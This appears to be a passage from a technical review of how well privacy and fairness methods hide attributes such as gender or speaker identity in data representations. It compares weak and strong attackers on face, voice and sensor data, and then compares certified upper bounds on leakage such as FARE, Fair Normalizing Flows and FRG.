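Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PASS*, compared the discriminator with a fresh attacker on six methods. These methods alter the data before a user shares it, so the attacker receives a modified recording or image instead of a hidden vector, but the test works the same way.

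Their first dataset, Motion Sense, contains accelerometer and gyroscope readings from 24 people. The task label is the activity, and the attributes to hide are gender and identity. Chen and colleagues rescale accuracy so that 0 equals always guessing the most common value and 100 equals the accuracy of a classifier on unprotected data.

| Attribute | Training discriminators, range over six methods | Fresh attackers, range over six methods |
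|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.0 to 18.2 | 56.0 to 65.7 |
| Identity | 0.0 to 7.3 | 30.8 to 49.8 |

For GAP, one of the six, the discriminator scored exactly zero for both gender and identity, while the fresh attacker reached 64.2 for gender and 49.5 for identity. Chen and colleagues produced both sets of scores themselves, so the table shows how far a discriminator's score can understate leakage, but it doesn't establish that every original paper relied on such a score.

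The gender scores may be too high for strangers, because the researchers split the recordings by trial and not by person.

On the other two datasets, Chen and colleagues report only the fresh attackers' scores. On recordings of spoken digits, the attackers scored between 69.0 and 88.9 for gender against five of the six methods. They scored 13.3 against GAP, but GAP also reduced the score for the digit, which it wasn't meant to hide, to 21.2. On celebrity photographs, the attackers scored 83.0 or more for gender against all six methods.

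The paper's own method, PASS, replaces each sample with one of 4,096 real samples from the training data. It picks the replacement at random, with probabilities learned so that people with different values of the attribute often receive the same replacement. Under the same attack, gender scored 0.0 on the sensor data, 0.0 on the voices and 4.9 on the photographs.

The voice result is weaker evidence of removal than it appears. One gender accounts for 80% of the recordings, and the rescaled score sets any accuracy below that majority rate to zero. The attacker's accuracy was 79.9%, so it scored zero, but gender could still leak at that accuracy, as shown in the section on baselines.

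Another classifier identified the speaker from the PASS output 49.8% of the time, compared with 1.7% for guessing among 60 speakers. This is consistent with the gender result, because each replacement clip could point to one likely speaker and still leave the usual four-to-one mix of genders among all the candidates. But it suggests a better attack, which would add up the identity classifier's probabilities for all speakers of each gender. Until someone tries that and reports balanced accuracy, the gender claim rests on little more than the failure of one medium-sized network.

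### Speakers the discriminator never heard

In *Privacy-Preserving Adversarial Representation Learning in ASR*, Srivastava, Bellet and colleagues (2019) studied a system in which a user's device encodes speech and sends the result to a server for transcription. To keep the server from recognising the speaker, they attached a discriminator over 251 speakers through a gradient reversal layer.

They then tested the encoder in two ways. The first test was to classify new recordings from the same 251 speakers. They froze the encoder and trained the discriminator for five more epochs before scoring it, which made the test slightly better than reusing the discriminator unchanged.

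The second test was verification, where an attacker compares recordings and decides whether they come from the same person. They trained a separate speaker-recognition system on the encoder's output and tested it on 29 people who were not in its training data. The usual score is the equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where the attacker rejects true matches as often as it accepts false ones. A lower EER means a stronger attack, and 50% is chance. At that threshold, balanced accuracy is 100% minus the EER.

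| Input to the attacker | Classification accuracy (chance 0.4%) | EER (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary audio features | 93.1% | 5.72% |
| Encoder without adversary | 46.3% | 23.07% |
| Encoder with adversary, weight 0.5 | 6.4% | 21.97% |
| Encoder with adversary, weight 2 | 2.5% | 19.56% |

The adversary removed nearly all speaker information as measured by classification, but none as measured by verification. By the verification measure, all the protection came from ordinary training for speech recognition. The adversary also raised the word error rate from 10.9% to 12.5%. The equal error rate (EER) for verification fell for both men and women, but with only 29 speakers, it is safer to conclude that the adversary failed to help than that it increased leakage.

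The most direct explanation is that the first test used the same 251 speakers whose classifier the encoder had learned to defeat. Srivastava and colleagues also mention the discriminator's capacity, the small number of speakers, and the discriminator's lack of training in verification. Their experiment can't separate these causes, because the second attacker had a different architecture and over ten times as many training recordings. Running the stronger attacker on the original 251 speakers would have helped separate them.

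Later work on hiding speakers has mostly changed the audio itself, making each recording sound like someone else. The VoicePrivacy challenges test such systems with an attacker trained on anonymised speech, so the attacker is already trained after removal, but it still underestimated the leakage. In *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge*, Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2025) invited teams to beat this standard attacker on seven systems. Eleven teams submitted results, and the best attacks lowered the equal error rate (EER) by 7 to 18 percentage points, or 25% to 44% of its previous value.

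On six of the seven systems, the winning team adapted a pretrained speaker-recognition network to the anonymised speech. The standard attacker was trained on only 921 speakers. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (2026) therefore attributes exaggerated EERs to attackers that generalise poorly. It also cites evidence that the timing of speech reveals speakers' identities after anonymisation, and the standard attacker was not designed to exploit timing.

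The ranking of the systems also changed. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* reports that the seven systems had an EER of at least 40% under the standard attacker and at least 20% under the best attackers. The 40% figure can't be right for all seven, because a 7-point drop that is at least a quarter of the original EER means the original was at most 28%.

Part of the privacy claim still held. The best systems kept an equal error rate (EER) above 25% against every attacking team, equivalent to a balanced accuracy below 75% for the attacker. Tomashenko and colleagues call this moderate protection.

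### Face matching as an attack

Face-recognition systems store a vector for each person, called a template, and compare new photographs with it. Several methods are designed to hide gender or age in the template without spoiling recognition. In *An Attack on Facial Soft-biometric Privacy Enhancement*, Osorio-Roig, Rathgeb and colleagues (2021) collected the claims for six of these methods and attacked two.

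The first, PFRNet, separates gender from identity inside the network. Its developers had reported that it raised a gender classifier's error rate on celebrity photographs from 1.8% to 43.5%. The second, PE-MIU, cuts the template into blocks and shuffles them. Its developers had reported that it lowered gender accuracy on one dataset from 89.50% to 50.23%.

Osorio-Roig and colleagues didn't train a classifier at all. Their attack uses the protection method and the system's own matching function:

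1. Apply the protection to a collection of photographs of people whose gender is known.
2. Compare the stolen template with every template in this collection.
3. Keep the most similar ones and let them vote, or average their scores for each gender.

The attack predicted gender with up to about 90% accuracy for both methods. It works because face-recognition systems tend to give two strangers a higher similarity score if they have the same gender, especially among the highest scores.

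Even if each of the 25 closest matches had only a 65% chance of sharing the target's gender, a majority vote would be right 94% of the time, assuming these chances were independent. Real matches are not independent, so the actual gain from voting would be smaller.

The original tests missed this because PE-MIU shuffles the numbers, and an ordinary classifier relies on each number being in the same place every time. The matching function has to work despite the shuffling, or the system could not recognise anyone. An attacker who can run the system can therefore use that function instead of building a way around the shuffling.

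Osorio-Roig and colleagues argue that accurate recognition more or less forces this leak, but that is too strong as a general claim. A system that gave each person a random code would recognise people perfectly, and the similarity of two strangers' codes would have nothing to do with gender. The attack did work on these two methods, but it leaves the claims for the other four untested. Some of those claims were modest anyway. For IVE, one of the four, the reported gender accuracy after protection was 77.9%, down from 94.8%.

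A vote among the nearest templates would be an easy extra test, even for newer work on face vectors that already uses fresh attackers, such as that of Öztürk and colleagues. The vote needs no training and uses a function that every face-recognition system already has.

### The cases together

The scores below are on different scales, so they are comparable within a row only.

| Method and hidden attribute | First attack | Stronger attack | Chance | Likely fault in the first attack |
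|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxEnt-ARL, sex | 50.00% | 85.18% | 50% | Unscaled inputs |
| Adversarial Forgetting, sex | 66.68% | 74.50% | 50% | Unscaled inputs |
| LAFTR, sex | 72.05% | 84.58% | 50% | Low capacity |
| Fair Normalizing Flows, sex | – | 59.56% | 50% | None found; the score is below the calculated limit of 61.12% |
| GAP, gender from motion | 0.0 (rescaled) | 64.2 (rescaled) | 0 | Reused discriminator |
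| PASS, gender from voice | – | 0.0 (rescaled) | 0 | None found, but the score can miss leakage |
| Speech encoder with adversary, speaker | 2.5% accuracy | 19.56% EER | 0.4% accuracy, 50% EER | Tested on the speakers used in adversarial training |
| Seven voice anonymisers, speaker | Standard attacker's EER | EER lower by 25% to 44%; best systems still above 25% | 50% EER | Attacker generalised poorly to new speakers |
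| PFRNet, gender from faces | 56.5% accuracy | Up to about 90% | 50% if balanced | Ignored the matching function |
| PE-MIU, gender from faces | 50.23% accuracy | Up to about 90% | 50% if balanced | Ignored the matching function |

Only the GAP row clearly involves a reused discriminator. An evaluator who had read about the 2018 result on tweets and trained a fresh attacker could still have made most of the other mistakes. None of the first attacks failed mainly because of a wrong baseline, but the PASS result shows how a majority-class baseline can hide the same problem in a re-test.

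### How often removal claims fail

We can't use this table to estimate what share of published removal claims are wrong, because researchers may be more likely to publish a re-test that breaks a method than one that confirms it. Suppose researchers re-test 100 methods and break 20. If they publish all 20 successful attacks but only 8 of the 80 failed ones, 71% of the published re-tests will report a broken method.

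The choice of methods is also a problem, because Gupta and colleagues, Balunović and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues were each introducing a new method and needed older ones that did worse. They had less reason to search hard for attacks on their own methods, so the methods with favourable results in the table were tested less thoroughly than those with unfavourable ones.

Some researchers tested their own methods, so rivalry doesn't explain every case. Srivastava and colleagues reported the failure of their own method. Terhörst led the work on PE-MIU and also helped develop the attack on it. Boddeti, one of the two developers of MaxEnt-ARL, later helped develop Obliviator, which he and his colleagues tested with ten attackers on every representation.

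The VoicePrivacy attacker challenge comes closest to a fair sample. Its organisers named seven systems before the teams attacked them, and the results cover all seven. Every system lost some of its apparent protection. But seven systems that the organisers picked from one competition are too few to estimate how often stronger attackers weaken published results in speech, let alone in other fields. That estimate would require a random sample of published methods, a fixed budget for attacking each, and a commitment to publish failed attacks.

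## When a proved bound can replace or complement an attack

Each attack in those re-tests gave a lower bound on leakage, which a better attacker could raise. A certificate gives an upper bound. For example, it might show with 95% confidence that no attacker, including any not yet built, can exceed 57% balanced accuracy on a representation.

Jovanović and colleagues list what such a statement needs before a data owner can rely on it:

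- It holds with high probability for the dataset the owner actually has, and not just on average over datasets.
- It allows for the limited size of that dataset.
- It doesn't require the data to follow a particular distribution.
- It covers every attacker, whatever its architecture.
- On real data, it comes out below 100%.

According to the paper, no earlier bound met all five requirements. One held only for mixtures of Gaussians, several covered only kernel attackers, and many contained a quantity that nobody can compute. The paper's method meets all five, but it assumes that the examples are independent draws from the population in which people will use the representation. Any certificate should also state that assumption.

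### Why continuous vectors resist certification

The best attacker compares how common each value of h is in the two groups. When h is a vector of 300 decimal numbers, almost every vector in the test sample appears only once, with one value of z. Each vector then seems to determine its attribute, so the estimated accuracy of the best attacker is 100% whether or not h and z are related.

A cleverer calculation can't fix this without further assumptions. In a population of ten billion distinct vectors scattered over a smooth cloud, where a coin flip has permanently fixed z for each vector, someone with the full list could read off z from h every time. But an evaluator who draws 10,000 examples has only about a 0.5% chance of drawing any vector twice. If no vector repeats, the labels are just independent coin flips, so the sample can't be distinguished from one drawn from a population where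 h and z are independent. A procedure that is valid for both populations must therefore nearly always return a bound of 100% for both.

Real encoders are unlikely to be this pathological, but that assumes some smoothness, and a proof has to make the assumption explicit. Obliviator's single-step encoder may have been a mild case, since neural networks failed to recover the attribute from its output but a narrow-kernel SVM succeeded.

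### The best attacker on a small table of counts

The problem disappears if h can take only a few values, because each value then occurs many times. Suppose that half the population has z = 1 and that 10,000 independent examples fall into four cells:

| Value of h | z = 0 | z = 1 | Share with the commoner value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,400 | 1,100 | 56% |
| B | 1,300 | 1,200 | 52% |
| C | 1,200 | 1,300 | 52% |
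| D | 1,100 | 1,400 | 56% |

The best attacker guesses the commoner value in each cell and is right on 5,400 examples, or 54%. No neural network can do better on these counts, since everyone in a cell has the same h. (If the groups differ in size, the attacker should compare the share of each group that falls in the cell.)

That 54% is still only an estimate. Jovanović and colleagues turn it into an upper bound in three steps, which work out as follows here:

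1. For each cell, compute an upper confidence limit on the share with the commoner value, using exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) intervals. Splitting a 4% chance of error over four cells and two sides leaves 0.5% for each limit. The limits are 58.6% for A and D, and 54.6% for B and C.
2. Average the limits, weighting each cell by how often it occurs in a second set of examples. If that set also has 10,000 examples, spread evenly over the cells, the average is 56.6%.
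3. Add an allowance for error in those weights. Hoeffding's inequality gives (b − a)·√(ln(1/ε)/(2n)), where a and b are the smallest and largest limits. With ε = 0.5%, this is only 0.06 points.

With 95.5% confidence, no attacker exceeds 56.6%. If the owner doesn't know how common z = 1 is in the population, confidence limits on that share use the remaining 0.5% of the 5% error allowance.

The bound weakens quickly as the number of cells grows. The next table shows what to expect from 10,000 examples when h and z are independent and the true maximum is 50%.

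| Cells | Examples per cell | Best attacker on the counts | Upper bound for all attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,500 | 51% | 53% |
| 100 | 100 | 54% | 71% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 62% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

The last row is the continuous case again.

### FARE: release only a few values

FARE, the method of Jovanović and colleagues, makes the table small by design. Its encoder is a decision tree, and everyone who reaches the same leaf gets the same vector. The tree chooses splits that minimise

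(1 − γ)·Gini(y) + γ·(½ − Gini(z)),

where Gini is 2p(1 − p) for a leaf with a share p of ones. It is 0 when everyone in the leaf has the same value and ½ when the leaf is evenly mixed. The tree therefore looks for leaves in which the task label is predictable and the attribute is not, with γ setting the balance.

The certificate holds at 95% confidence. It limits the gap between the groups in how often any classifier built on h answers "1", which is equivalent to limiting the attacker's balanced accuracy. Here are six of their runs, converted to balanced accuracy:

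| Setting | Maximum leaves | Task accuracy | Upper bound for all attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong emphasis on fairness | 3 | 73.5% | 51.4% |
| Strong emphasis on fairness | 50 | 77.7% | 54.1% |
| Intermediate | 3 | 78.6% | 53.4% |
| Intermediate | 50 | 80.5% | 59.6% |
| Emphasis on accuracy | 3 | 78.6% | 56.9% |
| Emphasis on accuracy | 50 | 81.2% | 65.2% |

The paper reports an accuracy loss of at most 1.5 points, but that figure compares FARE's most accurate trees with the raw data. A strong certificate reduces accuracy further, by nearly eight points in the table when the bound is lowered from 65.2% to 51.4%.

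Recipients who want to predict something else may also lose more accuracy. Jovanović and colleagues reused the representations of patients' health records for five new tasks and kept the gap between groups at or below 0.20. FARE was more accurate than Fair Normalizing Flows on three tasks, but five to six points less accurate on the other two.

They also attacked one of their own certificates. Using the same records, they trained 24 classifiers on a single representation, half of them to predict the attribute. All 24 stayed below the certified gap of 0.391, which corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 69.6%.

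If the examples aren't independent, the certificate can be far too low. When Jovanović and colleagues copied a census dataset up to 32 times, the bound tightened with every doubling, although the copies contained no new information. They did this to show the effect of sample size, and they warn that the tighter bounds don't apply to the original data. An owner who counts 50 messages from one person as 50 independent examples can also get a bound that is too low. Using one example per person in the certification data avoids this problem.

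The certificate also no longer holds if the population changes. A tree trained on 2015 data gave somewhat worse results on people from 2016. FARE can recompute the certificate in seconds, but it needs labelled data from the new population.

The 95% confidence level applies to one frozen encoder. An owner who certifies 50 trees on the same data and releases the one with the lowest bound must either divide the 5% error probability among all 50 or certify the chosen tree again on data from new people.

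### Fair Normalizing Flows: assume the input density

Balunović and colleagues keep h continuous and assume instead that the owner knows how the inputs are distributed in each group. Their encoder consists of two normalizing flows, which are invertible networks, one for each value of z. Only one input x from each group can lead to a given h, so the density of h follows from the density of that input and from how much the flow stretches space around it:

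log p(h | z) = log p(x | z) + log |det ∂x/∂h|, with x = f_z⁻¹(h).

When both densities can be computed, the best attacker can be too. To measure its success, the owner draws inputs from the two densities, encodes them and counts how often the attacker identifies the group correctly. About 21,800 draws per group are enough to estimate the total variation distance between the groups to within 0.02 at 95% confidence. The owner can make as many draws as needed because they come from a model of the data.

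The weak point is the model of the input densities, which the owner has to estimate in practice. The 95% confidence level covers only the random draws, not errors in that estimate. Balunović and colleagues prove that if each estimated density is within a total variation distance η of the true one, the true distance between the encoded groups is at most 2η above the calculated one. If η were 0.1, their bound of 61.12% on an adversary's accuracy for the census records would rise to 71.12%.

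η usually can't be measured, because that requires comparing a continuous density with a sample in which vectors never repeat. The paper acknowledges that the exact constants are often intractable and relies on its trained attackers having stayed below the bound, so an attack replaces the missing part of the proof. It also says that the effects of poor density estimates are largely unexplored, particularly in high dimensions, and proposes that regulators set rules for density estimation.

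The loss of accuracy varies by dataset. On the health records, one classifier's gap between groups fell from 0.39 to 0.08 while its accuracy dropped by 3.9%. On Crime, another standard fairness dataset, going from no protection to a bound of 61.5% lowered task accuracy from 85% to 69%. Stopping at a bound of 76.5% would have lowered it by only two points. The encoder also needs each person's z to choose the right flow, so the method can't be used when the owner doesn't have that information.

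### The 2025 method: assume the attacker is optimal

The FRG method in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lets the owner choose both the limit and the confidence level in advance. FRG trains an encoder and then a separate attacker on most of the data. It uses the rest to compute an upper confidence bound on the gap between the groups in how often the attacker outputs "1". If the bound is within the owner's limit, FRG releases the encoder. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found" and doesn't test another candidate, because repeated attempts would make a pass by chance more likely.

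The main experiments use 90% confidence. On the census records, the limits run from 0.04 to 0.16, equivalent to balanced accuracies of 52% to 58%. Under the theorem, the method has at most a 10% chance of releasing an encoder that exceeds the limit, provided that the attacker is the best possible one. The actual attacker is a trained neural network, as Luo and colleagues state among their assumptions. The 90% therefore accounts for chance variation in the test sample, but not for any leakage that the network failed to find.

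With a logistic regression as the attacker and enough data, the two round clouds from earlier would pass the test at a limit of 0.04, although the best attacker achieves a gap of 0.68.

A broken attacker that makes the same prediction for everyone is even more dangerous, because the encoder then passes however strict the leakage limit is. FRG compares the attacker's predictions on pairs of people, one from each group, and computes a Student's t interval for the average difference. If the predictions are all the same, every difference is zero, so the interval has no width and its upper end is zero. Unweighted training on unequal groups can produce such an attacker, and one gender makes up only a third of these census records.

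The experiments can't rule out such failures. Over 20 training runs per setting, FRG stayed within its limit at least 90% of the time. Even 20 successes out of 20 would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%. The researchers also used trained classifiers to count failures, and these may miss the same leaks that the method's attacker misses.

Luo and colleagues point out that FARE's certificates are often several times larger than the limits they wanted. But much of FARE's extra width comes from covering all attackers, so the comparison is uneven. Luo and colleagues also tried a version of their own method, FRG, that used a bound on mutual information and so didn't need an optimal attacker. That bound was too loose to leave a useful representation. FRG's bounds therefore seem to be tight largely because it assumes an optimal attacker.

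FRG's task performance is competitive with other methods at moderate limits, but strict limits reduce it substantially. When the gap on the census records had to be at most 0.035 with 99% confidence, the most useful encoders that passed had a task AUROC of only 0.59. No encoder passed when training used a smaller safety margin, while a larger margin let every encoder pass but lowered the task AUROC to 0.50, which made the representations useless for the task.

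### True bounds that nobody can compute

A bound can be correct for the population and still be impossible to calculate. Zhao and colleagues prove one for a binary attribute. Let H* be the uncertainty about z, in bits, that remains once h is known. Then any attacker without outside information about z is wrong at least

H* / (2·log₂(6/H*))

of the time. The formula is loose. With a balanced attribute and perfect removal, H* is 1 bit and the guaranteed error is 19.3%, although the true error is 50%. For a binary attribute, Fano's inequality is sharper. It gives the error e at which H₂(e) = H*, which is 50% here.

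The bigger problem is that finding H*, the lowest cross-entropy any attacker could achieve, requires the best attacker. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee finding that attacker, and they use the cross-entropy of the adversary they trained instead. Over the population, this value can overestimate H* but not underestimate it. Overestimating H* increases the guaranteed error, so a weak adversary makes the representation look safer.

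Logistic regression has a cross-entropy of 1 bit on the round clouds, so the formula gives a lower bound of 19.3% on every attacker's error rate. This bound is false, because the best attacker is wrong 16% of the time.

In the experiments, the attackers' errors stayed above the calculated bounds, but this is weak support for the bounds. If an attacker's probabilities are well calibrated, the theorem applies to its output as well as to h, so its error must exceed the bound calculated from its own cross-entropy, no matter how much a stronger attacker could recover.

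A second result from Zhao and colleagues links leakage to task accuracy. When the task label is more common in one group, the predictions of an accurate classifier must reveal something about group membership. Their inequality is loose here too, but a simpler version of the argument requires only counts. Suppose that 80% of one group and 20% of the other have y = 1, and that a classifier built on h is 90% accurate in both groups. It predicts y = 1 for at least 70% of the first group and at most 30% of the second. This gap of at least 40 points means that some attacker on h has a balanced accuracy of at least 70%. An evaluator can therefore refute a claim of independence without training an attacker.

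### A kernel measure near zero

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures how strongly the extended kernel coordinates of h vary together with z. As with MMD, a Gaussian kernel makes the population value zero only under independence, but a value near zero on a sample does not prove independence.

For a binary attribute coded as 0 and 1, with a share q of ones and an ordinary product as the kernel on z,

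HSIC = q²(1 − q)² · MMD²,

where MMD is the kernel distance that LEOPARD reduces. In the earlier one-dimensional example, where h reveals z completely, HSIC is about 0.0000014 if the groups are equally large and the kernel has a width of 3. With 10,000 independent examples, the standard estimate would average about 0.0000025 even if h and z were unrelated. Sampling noise can therefore hide a complete leak.

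More data or a narrower kernel would expose this particular leak, but a small HSIC would still not give an upper bound on leakage. With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is at most twice the total variation distance, so a clearly positive HSIC proves leakage, just as a successful attack does.

### When to certify and when to attack

Certification suits owners who can limit what they release. Risk bands and tabular records grouped into a few dozen types are good candidates. If recipients need only a yes-or-no decision, releasing the decision instead of a vector leaves two cells, and the bound will be close to the estimate. Sample size matters more than the choice of method. With 1,000 examples in each of ten cells and no leakage, the bound is about six points above the true value.

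For vectors from a text, image or speech encoder, a strong attack is the realistic option, since LEACE's guarantee covers only linear attackers. An owner could cluster the vectors and certify the cluster numbers, but would have to keep the original vectors private because the certificate wouldn't cover them. Jovanović and colleagues tried ordinary k-means clustering, which ignores the attribute, and got much worse results than with their trees.

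It is still worth attacking a representation that has a certified bound. With a finite table, the natural attacker learns the more common value in each cell from one set of people, then uses those values to make predictions for another set. In the four-cell example it would score about 54%, so the best attacker probably scores between 54% and 56.6%. If an attack clearly exceeds the bound, this may be one of the 5% of cases in which the certificate fails by chance, but I expect the cause is more often people who appear more than once in the data, a changed population or a bug.

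The attack should run on the file that recipients will get. If a program fills in each leaf's vector with medians calculated separately for the two groups, the cell counts and the 56.6% certificate stay the same, but the released numbers may reveal z for everyone. An attack on the released file would detect this leak immediately.

For Fair Normalizing Flows and FRG, attacks also test the assumption on which the guarantee rests. Those attackers should differ from the ones the researchers already used, and their failure doesn't prove the assumption. The wording of the guarantee should include the assumption in each case:

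| Method | Wording it permits |
|---|---|
| FARE | "With 95% confidence, no attacker who receives only these vectors exceeds 56.6% balanced accuracy on people from the sampled population." |
| Fair Normalizing Flows | "No attacker exceeds 61% if our estimates of the input densities are correct." |
| FRG | "With 90% confidence, no attacker exceeds 54%, provided that none is better than the one we trained." |
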